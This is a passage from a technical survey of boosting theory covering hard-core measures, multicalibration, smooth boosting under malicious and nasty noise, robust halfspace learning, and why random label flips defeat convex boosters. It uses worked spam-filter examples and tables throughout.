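Blanc and colleagues turn this into a statement about circuits by replacing each of the k bits with the output of a separate complicated function, which has its own block of b input bits. Any function of b bits has a circuit with on the order of 2ᵇ/b gates, and most functions need that many. For every dense set, computing one of the k functions exactly is enough for a small advantage, but getting 99% of all inputs right should take on the order of k times as many gates.

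Proving this is harder, because a circuit could approximate all k functions instead of computing a few exactly. Blanc and colleagues show that this saves at most a constant factor. It also matters that the k functions differ, because a theorem of Dietmar Uhlig's implies that a circuit could evaluate k copies of the same function while being about as small as a circuit for one copy.

Lu, Tsai and Wu had thought that an unconditional result would require lower bounds on circuit size "far beyond our reach". Blanc and colleagues avoid this obstacle by proving that a hard function exists without identifying one. They count circuits and show that there are too few of size s to approximate every function of this form.

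Kumar found a much shorter proof, which uses a random function of the first k input bits. For a suitable k, a counting argument again shows that circuits of size s cannot approximate most such functions well. But a small circuit can get a slight advantage from a coarse table, which splits the 2ᵏ possible inputs into blocks of 1,024 and stores only the more common answer in each block. On average, that answer is right for about 51.2% of the block, and the table is 1,024 times smaller than the full table. In general, an advantage of γ requires blocks of size on the order of 1/γ², which gives the loss of γ².

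The simple table works when all inputs count equally, but it fails under some other weightings. Kumar therefore first scrambles the answers with pseudorandom bits, a technique that Andreev, Clementi and Rolim introduced in 1997. This gives a small circuit with advantage γ under any distribution, dense or not.

Kumar's result also covers more cases. The theorem of Blanc and colleagues applies only when s lies between about 1/γ² and 2^(γ²n)/(γ²n), and no such s exists once γ is as small as 1/√n. Kumar's applies up to s of order 2ⁿ/n, as long as s is slightly larger than 1/γ². The best known proofs also lose a factor of ln(1/δ), which is about 4.6 at δ = 1%. It is not known whether this loss is necessary, or whether Yao's XOR lemma has to lose circuit size.

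### A hard-core measure from a forecaster's mistakes

A booster finds a hard-core measure by searching for a weighting of the examples on which its weak learner fails. Noarov and Roth obtain such a measure by weighting each example by the probability that a forecaster assigned to the wrong answer.

Let Y be 1 for spam and 0 for a legitimate email, and let p be the forecast probability of spam. The weight is w = |Y − p|. Let σ be the same label written as 1 for spam and −1 for a legitimate email. If the email is spam, w × σ = 1 − p. If it is legitimate, w × σ = −p. Both equal Y − p, the forecaster's signed error.

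If we multiply both sides of w × σ = Y − p by a weak rule h that returns 1 or −1, and sum over all the emails, the left side is the total weight of the emails that h gets right minus the total weight of those it gets wrong. The right side measures how strongly h correlates with the forecaster's errors. **If the errors are uncorrelated with every weak rule, every weak rule is right on exactly half of the weight.** The measure is then hard-core, and its density is the average of |Y − p|, the forecaster's expected error rate.

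Suppose a forecaster gives 500 emails a 90% chance of being spam and another 500 a 20% chance, and both forecasts match the actual frequencies.

| Forecast | Emails | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 450 spam | 0.1 | 45 |
| 90% | 50 legitimate | 0.9 | 45 |
| 20% | 100 spam | 0.8 | 80 |
| 20% | 400 legitimate | 0.2 | 80 |

The weights total 250, so the density is 25%. A rule that labels the first 500 emails spam and the others legitimate is right on 850 of the 1,000. Under the mistake weights, the emails it gets right have a total weight of 45 + 80 = 125 out of 250, no better than a coin toss.

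Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2008), in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, had already derived Impagliazzo's lemma from these weights. They prove that every function has a fairly simple predictor whose errors are nearly uncorrelated with all small circuits. If the function is δ-hard even for circuits large enough to compute that predictor, the predictor's error rate and the measure's density are both at least δ.

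Rescaling the weights can raise the density to 2δ. In the example, we multiply all the weights in each half of the table by the factor that makes the largest equal to 1. The four totals become 50, 50, 100 and 100, which gives a density of 30%. That is twice 15%, the lowest error rate of any rule that sees only the forecasts. The rescaled measure is hard-core if the forecaster's errors are uncorrelated with every weak rule among examples with the same forecast. This stronger condition is called multicalibration.

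Hu and Vadhan (2025), in *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy*, relate Holenstein's version of the lemma to a statement about randomness. A function is δ-hard for efficient algorithms exactly when its answers look to them like random answers that even a guesser with unlimited computing power would get wrong at least a fraction δ of the time. In the example, such a guesser who knew only that the chances of spam were 90% and 20% would be wrong 15% of the time. Hu and Vadhan also show that the proof doesn't need full multicalibration, only forecasts that pass a limited calibration test and whose errors are uncorrelated with the circuits overall.

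Noarov and Roth's measure does not require calibration, which their online forecaster could not achieve at the speed they want. The forecaster uses a single weak learner to find rules that correlate with its errors. In each round, it combines the weak learner's suggestion with a test for correlation between the forecasts and their own errors. It then picks a probability at which the combined test is neutral. If the test indicates at every probability that the forecast should be higher, the forecaster picks 100%, and if it always indicates that the forecast should be lower, 0%. In all these cases, no outcome can make the combined test correlate positively with that round's error, so correlations build up only slowly.

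After T rounds with an error rate of ρ, every weak rule's advantage on the mistake weights is at most A/(2√(ρT)) plus a smaller term, where the constant A depends on the weak learner. With A = 10, an error rate of 25% and a million rounds, the bound is about 0.01.

The same bound makes the forecaster a booster. Suppose that on every measure of density 5% or more, some weak rule has an advantage of at least 0.1. The mistake weights then cannot stay that dense for long, because they would form a hard-core measure, on which no weak rule has that advantage. With A = 10, the error rate falls to 5% within about 200,000 rounds.

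A variant that runs on the order of ln T copies of the weak learner gives a similar guarantee for every stretch of consecutive rounds. For example, the weak rules might work in January but fail on a new kind of spam in February. If the error stays high for long enough, February's mistake weights form a hard-core measure for that month.

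## Malicious noise: why the cap protects the weak learner

The cap that makes a hard-core measure dense also limits how much of the weak learner's input an adversary can corrupt. Leslie Valiant introduced malicious noise, the standard model of such an adversary, in 1985. Kearns and Li developed much of its theory in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993). They had in mind faulty teachers and unreliable transmission equipment, and they assumed worst-case errors because real errors rarely follow a convenient pattern.

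### What the adversary can do

Each time the learner asks for an example, the adversary provides one with probability η. Otherwise the learner gets a real email from the usual source with its correct label. The adversary may supply any email with any label. It has unlimited computing power and knows the correct labelling rule, the distribution of real emails and the current state of the learning algorithm. It does not know the algorithm's future coin tosses or which real emails will come next. The learner must still reach a low error on new, uncorrupted emails.

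In a stronger version of the model, the source first draws all the examples. Coin tosses then determine which ones to corrupt, and the adversary replaces those after seeing the full set. Servedio's results also hold in this version.

Even the stronger malicious adversary cannot choose which real emails the learner loses. Under nasty noise, which Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced in 2002, the adversary sees the whole clean collection and picks which examples to replace, and only the number of replacements is random. Suppose 20 of 1,000 emails belong to a new scam and η is 2%. Malicious noise replaces each scam email with probability 2%, so most likely all 20 survive. A nasty adversary can use all its replacements on those 20, so the learner may never see the scam.

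### How the cap keeps noise within tolerance

Suppose a weak learner can tolerate corruption in up to a fraction τ of the weight. The argument for a smooth booster then has four steps.

1. On any distribution of density κ, the weak learner returns a rule with advantage γ as long as corrupted examples hold at most τ of the weight.
2. A fraction η of the collection is corrupted.
3. Under the cap, that fraction never holds more than η/κ of the weight.
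4. So if η is at most κτ, the weak learner succeeds in every round, and the booster finishes with its usual guarantee.

Servedio applies this to the earlier weak learner, which withstands 10% corruption, and a collection that is 1% corrupt, so ten of 1,000 emails are bad. If the booster never gives an example more than 10/m of the weight (κ = 10%), the ten bad emails together hold at most 10%, which the weak learner can handle. If the booster allows 20/m (κ = 5%), they can hold 20%, and the guarantee no longer holds.

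Step 3 holds for every set of ten emails, even if the adversary uses knowledge of the algorithm to design emails that will rise to the cap and stay there.

This protection weakens as the target error falls. SmoothBoost's κ is also its error bound, so halving κ halves both the guaranteed error and the noise the method can withstand. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, state the general result implicit in Servedio's paper: a weak learner that withstands malicious noise at rate τ on every distribution yields a strong learner that reaches error ε despite malicious noise at a rate of order ετ.

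Most of the difficulty is in step 1. Suppose a rule is 60% accurate on clean emails and wrong on every corrupted one. Its overall accuracy stays above 50% only if the corrupted emails hold less than a sixth of the weight. If the rule is only 51% accurate on clean emails, the limit drops to about 2%. Weak learners with small advantages can therefore tolerate little corruption, whatever the booster does.

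### Linear threshold rules

Servedio's main application is to linear threshold rules, also called halfspaces. Such a rule multiplies each feature of an email by a coefficient, adds up the results, and labels the email spam if the total is positive. For features x and coefficients u, the label is the sign of u·x, so a flat boundary separates spam from legitimate mail.

We assume that no email vector is longer than R and that every clean email has a total of at least ξ in absolute value, so no clean email lies too close to the boundary. Only the ratio s = ξ/(R‖u‖) matters. With Euclidean length, s is the distance from the boundary to the nearest possible clean email, as a fraction of R. Papers often call s a margin, but "separation" is less confusing because s describes the data rather than a vote.

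The weak learner multiplies each email's features by its label, +1 or −1, which puts every correctly labelled email on the same side of the boundary as u. It then takes the weighted average of the results, z, which should point roughly the same way as u. The weak rule is h(x) = z·x/(R‖z‖), which always lies between −1 and 1.

Servedio proves that this rule has an advantage of at least s/4 on any distribution of density κ if at most a fraction κs/4 of the collection is corrupted. The proof is simpler in units where R and ‖u‖ are both 1, so ξ = s.

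- A clean email adds at least s times its weight to z·u. A corrupted one can subtract as much as its entire weight.
- The cap now enters. The corrupted emails hold at most (κs/4)/κ = s/4 of the weight.
- So z·u is at least (1 − s/4)s − s/4. Since s is at most 1, this is at least 3s/4 − s/4 = s/2.
- A vector is at least as long as its component in any direction, so ‖z‖ is at least s/2. The weighted average of y × h(x) is z·z/‖z‖ = ‖z‖, and the advantage is half of that, at least s/4.

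At s = 0.2, one corrupted email can cancel five clean ones of the same weight. The learner still returns rules with an advantage of at least 0.05 when the corrupted share is 5%.

To reach error ε on new emails, Servedio runs SmoothBoost with κ = ε/4 and γ = s/4. Up to a fraction κs/4 = εs/16 of the collection may then be corrupt. A collection can by chance contain a larger fraction of bad emails than the noise rate η, so the theorem allows a factor of two and requires η to be at most εs/32. **The tolerated noise rate is thus of order ε × ξ/(R‖u‖)**, and the number of examples needed is of order (R‖u‖/(ξε))², ignoring logarithmic factors. For ε = 10% and s = 0.2, the noise limit is one email in 1,600, and the sample-size formula gives 2,500 examples before constants and logarithms.

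These figures are no better than those for much older methods. Servedio covers a family of ways to measure length, and in two special cases the bounds essentially match those for the Perceptron, a learning rule from the 1950s, and its relative Winnow. Servedio's 2000 version, based on AdaBoost, had matched their sample sizes but did not appear to withstand malicious noise. The cap added this tolerance, and the four-step argument also works for weak learners that don't use averaging.

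### From the corrupted collection to new emails

SmoothBoost guarantees that fewer than a fraction ε/4 of all the emails it was given, clean and bad, end with a margin of θ or less. At least half of the emails are clean, so at most a fraction ε/2 of the clean ones have a margin that low. Coin tosses decided which emails the adversary replaced, so the clean ones are still a fair sample of the source.

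Low error on a fair sample is not enough by itself to show that a linear rule will work on new emails. With 5,000 features and 2,500 emails, some linear rule can typically reproduce any labelling of the sample, even one made by coin tosses.

The margin excludes such rules. Every weak rule is linear with coefficients of total length at most 1/R, and so is their average. A rule with such small coefficients can produce a large margin only if it agrees with a strong pattern in the data. Servedio had shown earlier that the fat-shattering dimension of these rules, the largest number of examples for which they can produce every possible labelling with clearance μ on each example, is at most about 2 log(4n)/μ², where n is the number of features. This bound grows only with the logarithm of n, so thousands of irrelevant features do little harm.

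A theorem by Peter Bartlett and John Shawe-Taylor finishes the proof. It bounds the error on new emails by the fraction of sample emails with a margin below θ, plus a term that shrinks as √(d/m), where d is the fat-shattering dimension at clearance θ/16. Since θ is about s/8, d grows as 1/s², and the extra term falls below ε/2 once m is of order 1/(sε)², which gives the required sample size. This last step would be unproven for a booster with the same cap but no guaranteed margin.

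### A limit for every learner

Kearns and Li proved that for almost any class of rules, no learner can guarantee an error of ε once the malicious noise rate reaches ε/(1 + ε), even with unlimited data and computing power.

An example with ε = 10%, where the limit is 1/11, shows why. Suppose newsletters make up 10% of mail, and the learner can correctly label everything except newsletters, which may or may not count as spam. Out of 1,100 examples, the adversary supplies about 100, all newsletters with the wrong label. The other 1,000 include about 100 newsletters with the correct label. The learner therefore gets about 100 newsletters marked spam and 100 marked legitimate, whichever label is correct. Any fixed answer is wrong in one of the two cases, and the error is then 10%.

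A learner that tosses a coin for each newsletter has an expected error of 5% in both cases. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proves that randomising halves the best achievable error in general, from η/(1 − η) for fixed rules to half of that, and that a number of examples proportional to the richness of the class is enough. The best previous result with so few examples, from 1999, reduced the error only to 6/7 of the fixed-rule optimum. For nasty noise, the best error falls from 2η to 1.5η, or to η if the learner knows the distribution of emails.

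Blanc's learner replaces boosting with a search for a random mixture of small majority votes. Each step must find the rule in the class that makes the fewest mistakes, which can be very hard to compute for threshold rules. Servedio's algorithm runs in polynomial time, but in the example with ε = 10% and s = 0.2 it withstands only 0.06% noise, while the limit for fixed rules is 9.1%.

### No booster can have a much tighter cap

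Following a suggestion from Valiant, Servedio also uses the Kearns and Li limit to prove that no booster can match SmoothBoost's guarantee of error below κ with a cap 64 times tighter. Under that cap, no example would get more than 1/(64κm) of the weight, and the booster would withstand more noise than any learner can.

Suppose emails have two yes/no features, exactly one of which determines whether an email is spam, and the learner doesn't know which. In the measure of length Servedio uses for this case, the separation s is 1, so the averaging learner tolerates a corrupted share of 1/4 and returns rules with an advantage of 1/4.

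Now let the noise rate be 2ε and run the supposed booster with κ = ε/4. In a large collection, the corrupted fraction is almost certainly at most 4ε. The cap is 1/(16εm), so the corrupted emails hold at most 4ε/(16ε) = 1/4 of the weight, and every round succeeds. The final rule is wrong on less than ε/4 of the collection and at most ε/2 of its clean part. There are only four kinds of email, so a large enough sample keeps the error on new mail below ε. But learning to this error is impossible once the noise rate reaches ε/(1 + ε), and 2ε exceeds that, so the supposed booster can't exist.

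The constant 64 is loose. By the earlier argument about blind sets, a booster with γ = 1/4 cannot guarantee an error below a quarter of its density, which already rules out any cap more than four times tighter. Servedio's proof is interesting mainly because it derives a limit on boosting from a limit on learning.

### When a cap is not enough

A cap limits how much weight the corrupted emails hold but not how far each one pulls the average. This is a serious problem when there are many features. If emails are spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, a typical one lies about 0.01 from a boundary through the centre. One corrupted email can then cancel about a hundred clean ones. Some clean emails also lie arbitrarily close to the boundary, so the emails lack the separation that Servedio's theorem requires.

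*Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Klivans, Long and Servedio, 2009) starts from the fact that corrupted examples do the most damage when they all pull in the same direction. This makes them detectable, because they add unusual variance in that direction. For examples spread evenly over the ball, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Find the direction w in which the average of (w·x)² is largest. This is principal component analysis, a standard technique.
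2. If that average is below 10 log(m)/n, go to step 4.
3. Remove every example for which (w·x)² is at least 10 log(m)/n, and return to step 1.
4. Average the remaining examples, each multiplied by its label, and use the result as the coefficients of the final rule.

Clean examples have an average squared projection of about 1/n in every direction, so few of them reach the threshold. Klivans and colleagues show that each pass removes at least 4m log(m)/n corrupted examples and at most about 6n log(m) clean ones. When m is much larger than n², nearly all the removed examples are corrupted.

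Some corrupted examples survive, but they can no longer all point in nearly the same direction. If they make up a fraction η of the remaining examples, they shift the average by at most order √(η log(m)/n), while the clean examples pull it towards the right answer by order 1/√n. The error depends on the ratio of these two amounts, so √n cancels and the error is of order √(η log m). The algorithm therefore tolerates noise of order ε²/log(n/ε), which barely depends on the number of features n. The previous best bound shrank roughly as n^(-1/4), but it was proportional to ε instead of ε², so it can still be better when n is moderate and ε is small.

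Boosting, which has not been used so far, becomes necessary for isotropic log-concave distributions, because averaging may give only a weak rule for them even without noise. This broad family includes normal distributions and uniform distributions over convex shapes, rescaled to have the same variance in every direction. However, a booster changes the distribution, which could raise the noise rate and ruin the regularity that outlier removal relies on.

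A smooth booster with κ = ε limits both kinds of damage because it makes no event more than 1/ε times as likely. The noise rate rises to at most η/ε. Clean examples far from the centre, which are exponentially rare at first, remain rare enough for the variance test to work. At most ε/2 of the original distribution lies within ε/4 of the boundary, so at most half of any reweighted distribution does, which leaves enough examples farther away for averaging to work. The resulting algorithm tolerates noise of order ε³/log²(n/ε). Klivans and colleagues attribute the extra factor of ε to the booster's reweighting.

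One can also keep the cap and use a weak learner with a larger advantage. *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise* (Long and Servedio, 2011) uses one that generates about log(1/s) threshold rules at random, without using the data, and takes their majority vote. Most such votes are useless, but a fraction of order s² have an advantage of order s√log(1/s). The weak learner generates many votes and keeps the one that does best on its input, so corrupted examples can influence only this final choice. Combined with MadaBoost, the method tolerates noise of order εs√log(1/s), where the extra factor √log(1/s) is about 2 at s = 0.01.

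The gain is small, but Long and Servedio also prove that a large class of standard methods cannot match it. These methods choose coefficients by minimising a convex penalty for mistakes. For some distributions with separation s, they fail once the noise rate reaches 16εs.

### Constant noise rates since 2024

*Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (2021) recounts that it was an open question for decades whether an efficient algorithm could tolerate noise of order ε. Awasthi, Balcan and Long settled the question in 2017 for isotropic log-concave distributions. In 2020, Kunal Talwar assumed a separation and a mixture of log-concave clusters, and obtained a tolerance of order s, which does not depend directly on ε. Shen removed the dependence on s as well in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2024).

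Shen's algorithm uses capped weights even though it has no weak learner or rounds of boosting. It gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, limits the weighted variance in every direction, and requires the average weight to be at least 1 − ξ, where ξ is an upper bound on the corrupted fraction. The weights therefore form a measure of density at least 1 − ξ. The algorithm then picks the coefficients that minimise the hinge loss under these weights. The density requirement prevents it from discarding much clean data when it lowers the weight of suspicious examples, whereas the cap in a smooth booster limits how much the booster can raise the weight of hard examples.

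The proof compares the pull of clean emails on the rule with the pull of corrupted ones. Around almost every clean email, a thin slab parallel to the boundary contains a constant fraction of the clean data, and together these neighbours pull the rule towards the right answer with a force of order s per email. In Talwar's unweighted version, aligned corrupted emails could pull with a force of order η, so η had to stay below the order of s. Shen's variance limit reduces their pull to the order of √(η/n). Since s must be at least of order 1/√n anyway, η can be a constant.

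The theorem requires η to be at most 2⁻³², or one example in 4.3 billion. The separation must be at least 16 log(2/ε)/√n, which is about 0.08 for ε = 1% and a million features. Shen made little effort to improve this constant noise rate but points out that the approach cannot get it close to 1/2. *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Zeng and Shen, 2025) extends the result to rules that use only a few of many features, with far fewer examples.

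A constant noise rate does not contradict the Kearns and Li limit, which shrinks with ε, because their argument needs a disputed kind of email rare enough for the adversary to match. Shen allows at most 64 equally common clusters, so each holds at least about 1.6% of the clean data, and an adversary who controls one example in 4.3 billion has too few to match any of them. *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning* (Li, 2026) makes this precise. Even with clean, well-separated clusters, no learner can guarantee an error below η/(2(1 − η)), but the cases that prove this must have on the order of 1/η clusters.

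Li also explains why Shen's constant is so small. A variance test can miss examples that the adversary places inside two small, distant clusters of clean data, because the total variance stays within the limit. No test that ignores labels can distinguish the planted emails from their neighbours, and their pull remains proportional to √η. A test of fourth powers would detect that these clusters now hold too much of the data. Tests of the 2t-th power reduce the pull to the order of η^(1 − 1/(2t)). At η = 1% and ignoring constants, the pull is 10% for the variance test, 3.2% for fourth powers and 2.2% for sixth powers.

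Higher powers take more computing time, and the tolerated noise never exceeds a quarter of the fraction of clean data in a slab. With Shen's 64 clusters, that fraction is 1/256 in the proof, so the tolerated noise is at most about 0.1%. Li's barriers apply only to methods that test moments in this way, and a different method might do better.

The table omits constant factors, except in Shen's row.

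| Method | Assumption about clean data | Tolerated noise | Capped weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Li, random subsamples | none | ε/n | no |
| Servedio | separation s | εs | yes, smooth booster |
| Klivans and colleagues | uniform on a ball | ε²/log(n/ε) | no, outliers removed |
| Klivans and colleagues | isotropic log-concave | ε³/log²(n/ε) | yes, smooth booster |
| Long and Servedio | separation s | εs√log(1/s) | yes, smooth booster |
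| Awasthi, Balcan and Long | isotropic log-concave | ε | yes, no booster |
| Talwar | separation and log-concave clusters | s | no |
| Shen | separation and log-concave clusters | 2⁻³² | yes, no booster |

### Does the protection extend to nasty noise?

For Servedio's threshold rules, the guarantee still holds when the adversary chooses which emails to replace. The proof that the averaging learner works depends on how many emails are corrupted, not on how the adversary picked them. Extending the result to new emails requires one change. The surviving clean emails are no longer a fair sample, so the argument uses the original collection, which is. The corrupted collection differs from the original only in the replaced emails, which are far fewer than the mistakes the proof already allows.

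A general weak learner is harder to deal with, since its tolerance may have been proved only for malicious noise. Blanc, Huang and colleagues show that such a proof is enough if the learner works on every distribution. A nasty adversary in effect deletes a fraction η of the data and adds as much of its own. Malicious noise already covers the additions. The deletions change the distribution of clean emails, which the learner can also handle. In the scam example, it learns to filter mail as if the scam did not exist. Its error on real mail is then higher by at most about η, the share of mail that the adversary hid. Smooth boosting therefore turns a weak learner that withstands malicious noise at rate τ into a strong learner that withstands nasty noise at a rate of order ετ.

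The equivalence fails for learners designed for one known distribution. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Blanc, Huang and colleagues construct problems for which the tolerable rate of malicious noise exceeds that of nasty noise by an arbitrarily large factor. In these problems, some examples reveal the bits of a secret key, and the key determines the labels of the rest. A malicious adversary can add an example that contradicts a bit, but the true example usually remains, so the learner can detect that the bit is in doubt. A nasty adversary can replace the true examples, so the learner sees no contradiction.

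The gap shrinks to a factor of two for algorithms whose output doesn't change when someone adds the same email twice with opposite labels. The averaging learner has this property when the examples have equal weights, because the two copies cancel. SmoothBoost doesn't have it, because its first rule gets one copy right and the other wrong, so the copies have different weights from the second round on.

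## Random and arbitrary label errors: where a cap is not enough

A smooth booster can cope with bad examples designed by an adversary, but only when they are rare. Ordinary label errors are unplanned and much more common. A tired annotator, for example, may mislabel one email in five. Capped weights help less against such errors than one might expect.

### Four models of bad data

*Boosting in the Presence of Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) compares three models in which only the labels are wrong. Under random classification noise, every label flips independently with the same probability η < 1/2. Under Massart noise, the probability can differ from example to example, up to a limit η. For instance, readers are more likely to mistake a cursive "e" for an "a" than to misread a capital letter. The learner doesn't know which examples are unreliable. In the agnostic model,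 the labels can be anything, and the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best rule in some reference class.

| Model | What goes wrong | What boosters can promise |
|---|---|---|
| Random | each label flips with probability η | error just above η, measured against the true rule |
| Massart | each label flips with an unknown probability of at most η | error just above η, measured against the noisy labels |
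| Agnostic | any labels | error just above that of the best rule in the reference class |
| Malicious | an adversary replaces a fraction η of examples, inputs included | error ε if η is small compared with ε |

Each guarantee assumes a weak learner that tolerates the same kind of noise, so a booster for a harsher noise model doesn't automatically work for a milder one. For example, agnostic noise is harsher than Massart noise, but an agnostic booster needs an agnostic weak learner. Even weak agnostic learning is computationally intractable for linear threshold rules, although an efficient Massart learner for them exists.

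### What 20% random flips do to capped weights

Random flips destroy little information. If 20% of labels flip, a rule with a true error of e disagrees with a fraction 0.2 + 0.6e of the labels. A perfect rule disagrees with 20% of them and a rule with a true error of 10% disagrees with 26%, so the flips don't change which rules have the lowest error. With enough unweighted data, a learner can cancel out the noise.

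Reweighting breaks this relationship because the weights depend on the labels. Suppose SmoothBoost receives 1,000 emails, 200 of them with flipped labels, and its vote already matches the true rule. The vote disagrees with exactly those 200 labels, so all 200 emails have weight 1. The weights of the other 800 keep falling, so the flipped emails make up a growing share of the total weight.

| Density | Flipped emails' share of the weight | Weighted accuracy of the true rule |
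|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 80% | 20% |

With γ = 0.1, the true rule satisfies the weak learner's guarantee only while the density is at least 50%. If the user stops at that density, SmoothBoost guarantees only that the vote disagrees with fewer than half of the labels, which is worthless. If the user asks for 5% error, the booster has to continue until the vote reproduces most of the flips or the weak learner fails.

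The cap worked against malicious noise because the corrupted fraction was much smaller than κ. At a noise rate of 20%, no useful κ keeps the share of weight on emails with flipped labels small.

### Dietterich's experiments

The best-known early evidence that noise harms boosting comes from Dietterich (1999), *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*. A decision tree classifies an example by applying a series of tests to its features. Dietterich compared single trees with AdaBoost and with bagging, which trains each tree on a random resample of the data and takes a vote. On 33 standard datasets without added noise, AdaBoost did significantly better than single trees on 17 and worse on none. It did better than bagging on eight and worse on one.

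Dietterich then gave 5%, 10% or 20% of the examples in nine of the datasets a random wrong label.

| Wrong labels added | AdaBoost against a single tree (wins–losses–ties) | AdaBoost against bagging |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6–0–3 | 5–0–4 |
| 5% | 3–3–3 | 1–5–3 |
| 10% | 2–3–4 | 1–6–2 |
| 20% | 3–6–0 | 0–6–3 |

Dietterich picked nine datasets on which the methods already differed, so they were not a random selection. The significance test also tends to find differences too often. Still, these problems don't easily explain a reversal from five wins to six losses.

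Dietterich also tracked the weights on a medical dataset called "sick", where 560 of the 2,800 examples were corrupted. The corrupted 20% soon held half of the total weight. AdaBoost's update produces exactly this share when a rule is right on the clean examples and wrong on the corrupted ones.

These results made a cap look like the natural remedy, but Dietterich did not test one.

### Four examples that defeat convex boosters

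Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that a family of boosters fails when labels are flipped at random. An example's score is the weighted vote multiplied by its label, so it is positive if the vote is right. A potential function assigns a penalty to each score, and these boosters choose votes that reduce the total penalty. An example's weight is the steepness of the penalty at its current score.

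The theorem covers penalties that are convex, never rise as the score rises, have a continuous slope that is negative at zero, and approach zero for high scores. Convexity means that an example's weight never falls as its score gets worse. AdaBoost's penalty is e^(−score), which gets steeper without limit as the score gets worse. MadaBoost uses the same penalty for positive scores, but for negative ones it uses the straight line 1 − score, whose constant slope of −1 caps the weight at 1. The penalty is still convex with this straight section, so the theorem covers MadaBoost.

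For every such penalty and every flip rate between 0 and 1/2, Long and Servedio construct four examples that the booster learns perfectly without noise, but with noise it misclassifies two of them. Only three of the examples are distinct, and the two weak rules return numbers between −1 and 1. Suppose all four examples are spam, so a positive number is correct.

| Email | Copies | Rule A | Rule B |
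|---|---|---|---|
| "large margin" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "penalizer" | 2 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| "puller" | 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

In the proof, the small number (0.02 here) depends on the penalty and the flip rate. Rule A alone classifies every email correctly. Without noise, a booster can give rule A a huge vote, which raises all four scores and brings the penalty close to zero.

Now suppose each label flips with probability 10%. The large-margin email is sometimes marked legitimate, and a huge vote for rule A gives that copy a very large penalty. This limits rule A's vote to about 2.7, which leaves the other three emails with scores near 0.05. Rule B can raise their combined score with less added penalty, because each unit of vote for it raises the puller's score by 0.10 and lowers each penalizer's by only 0.02. The table gives the expected penalties under MadaBoost's potential.

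| | Best vote using rule A alone (A = 2.8) | Vote with the lowest penalty (A = 2.7, B = 7.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Large margin | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Both penalizers | 1.91 | 2.14 |
| Puller | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| **Total** | **3.30** | **3.17** |
| Score of each penalizer | 0.06 (right) | −0.09 (wrong) |

The booster prefers two cheap mistakes to one expensive one, and its accuracy on the clean emails drops to 50%.

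This failure occurs even though the weights are not concentrated on a few examples. At the lowest penalty, the density of MadaBoost's weights is about 67%, so no example has more than 1.5 times its equal share. Under these weights neither rule has any advantage, so the weak learner can no longer provide the advantage that SmoothBoost's guarantee assumes. The failure is therefore consistent with that guarantee. It is also consistent with Servedio's result on malicious noise, where the tolerated rate shrinks with the separation. With a separation of 0.02 and a target error of 10%, the tolerated rate is only about one corrupted email in 16,000.

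Stopping early and limiting the total size of the votes are standard precautions, but they don't help either. Long and Servedio rotate the examples so that the booster reaches the bad vote in its first round, before early stopping can prevent it. For any limit set in advance on the size of the votes, they use two kinds of email on which the rules return (0.04, −0.02) and (−0.02, 0.04), or smaller numbers in the same proportion, with slightly more emails of the first kind. An equal vote is right on both kinds. But when all scores are tiny, the penalty is almost a straight line, so raising a score that is already positive lowers the penalty as much as correcting a mistake does. The booster therefore puts its whole vote on the first rule and gets the second kind wrong.

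The theorem covers idealised versions of the boosters, which differ from the published AdaBoost and MadaBoost in details such as step size. Long and Servedio say only that their analysis "strongly suggests" the published versions are vulnerable too.

### Testing boosters with bounded weights

Long and Servedio also ran one of the few direct experiments on a capped booster, MadaBoost, under random label flips. They built 100 datasets of 4,000 examples with 21 yes/no features, again made up of large-margin examples, pullers and penalizers. Before the flips, an equal vote of all 21 features classifies every example correctly. With 10% random flips, the average training error after 100 rounds was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost. The cap helped, but MadaBoost still did far worse than the equal vote would have.

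Sypherd, Stromberg and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothly Giving up*, used the same kind of data to test boosters whose example weights eventually fall as the score gets worse. Their AdaBoost.α has one setting, α, which gives ordinary AdaBoost at 1/2, logistic boosting at 1, and a non-convex penalty above 1. The table shows an example's weight relative to its weight at a score of zero.

| Score | AdaBoost | Logistic (α = 1) | MadaBoost | AdaBoost.α with α = 2 |
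|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| −1 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.1 |
| −5 | 148 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.23 |

Logistic boosting also limits each example's weight to at most twice its starting value. With 10% of the labels flipped and weak rules that each made a single test, neither logistic boosting nor AdaBoost improved with more rounds. The versions with α above 1 kept improving and gained about 25% in accuracy on clean test data. This suggests that a booster needs to reduce the weight of examples it has little hope of classifying correctly, whereas a cap only stops that weight from growing.

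A non-convex penalty is harder to minimise than a convex one, and the results varied more between runs when α was large. Sypherd and colleagues prove that a good solution to the four-example problem exists for every finite α above 1, but a training run may not find it.

*Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (2025) introduces another method, RMBoost, and reports that it classifies clean data nearly as well as AdaBoost and loses only a little accuracy when labels are noisy, including at noise rates of 10% and 20%.

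### Is convexity to blame?

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, argue that the weak point is the class of linear votes and that readers of the theorem have blamed the wrong component. They present a booster called ModaBoost that minimises convex penalties in the same general way but can build other kinds of rule. It fails on Long and Servedio's examples when it uses linear votes, but with decision trees, among other classes, it finds the best possible classifier for these examples at any flip rate below 1/2.

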